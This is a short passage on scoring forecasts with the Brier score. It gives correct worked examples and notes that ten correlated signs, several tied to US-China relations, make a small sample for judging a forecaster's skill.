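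If the forecaster had given a probability for each sign, readers could also have scored the forecasts. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the sign appears (0.2²) and 0.64 if it does not (0.8²), while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Even so, ten signs are a small sample, and they are not independent. Several depend on relations between the United States and China, so a forecaster who guessed right about that rivalry could appear skilled across much of the list.
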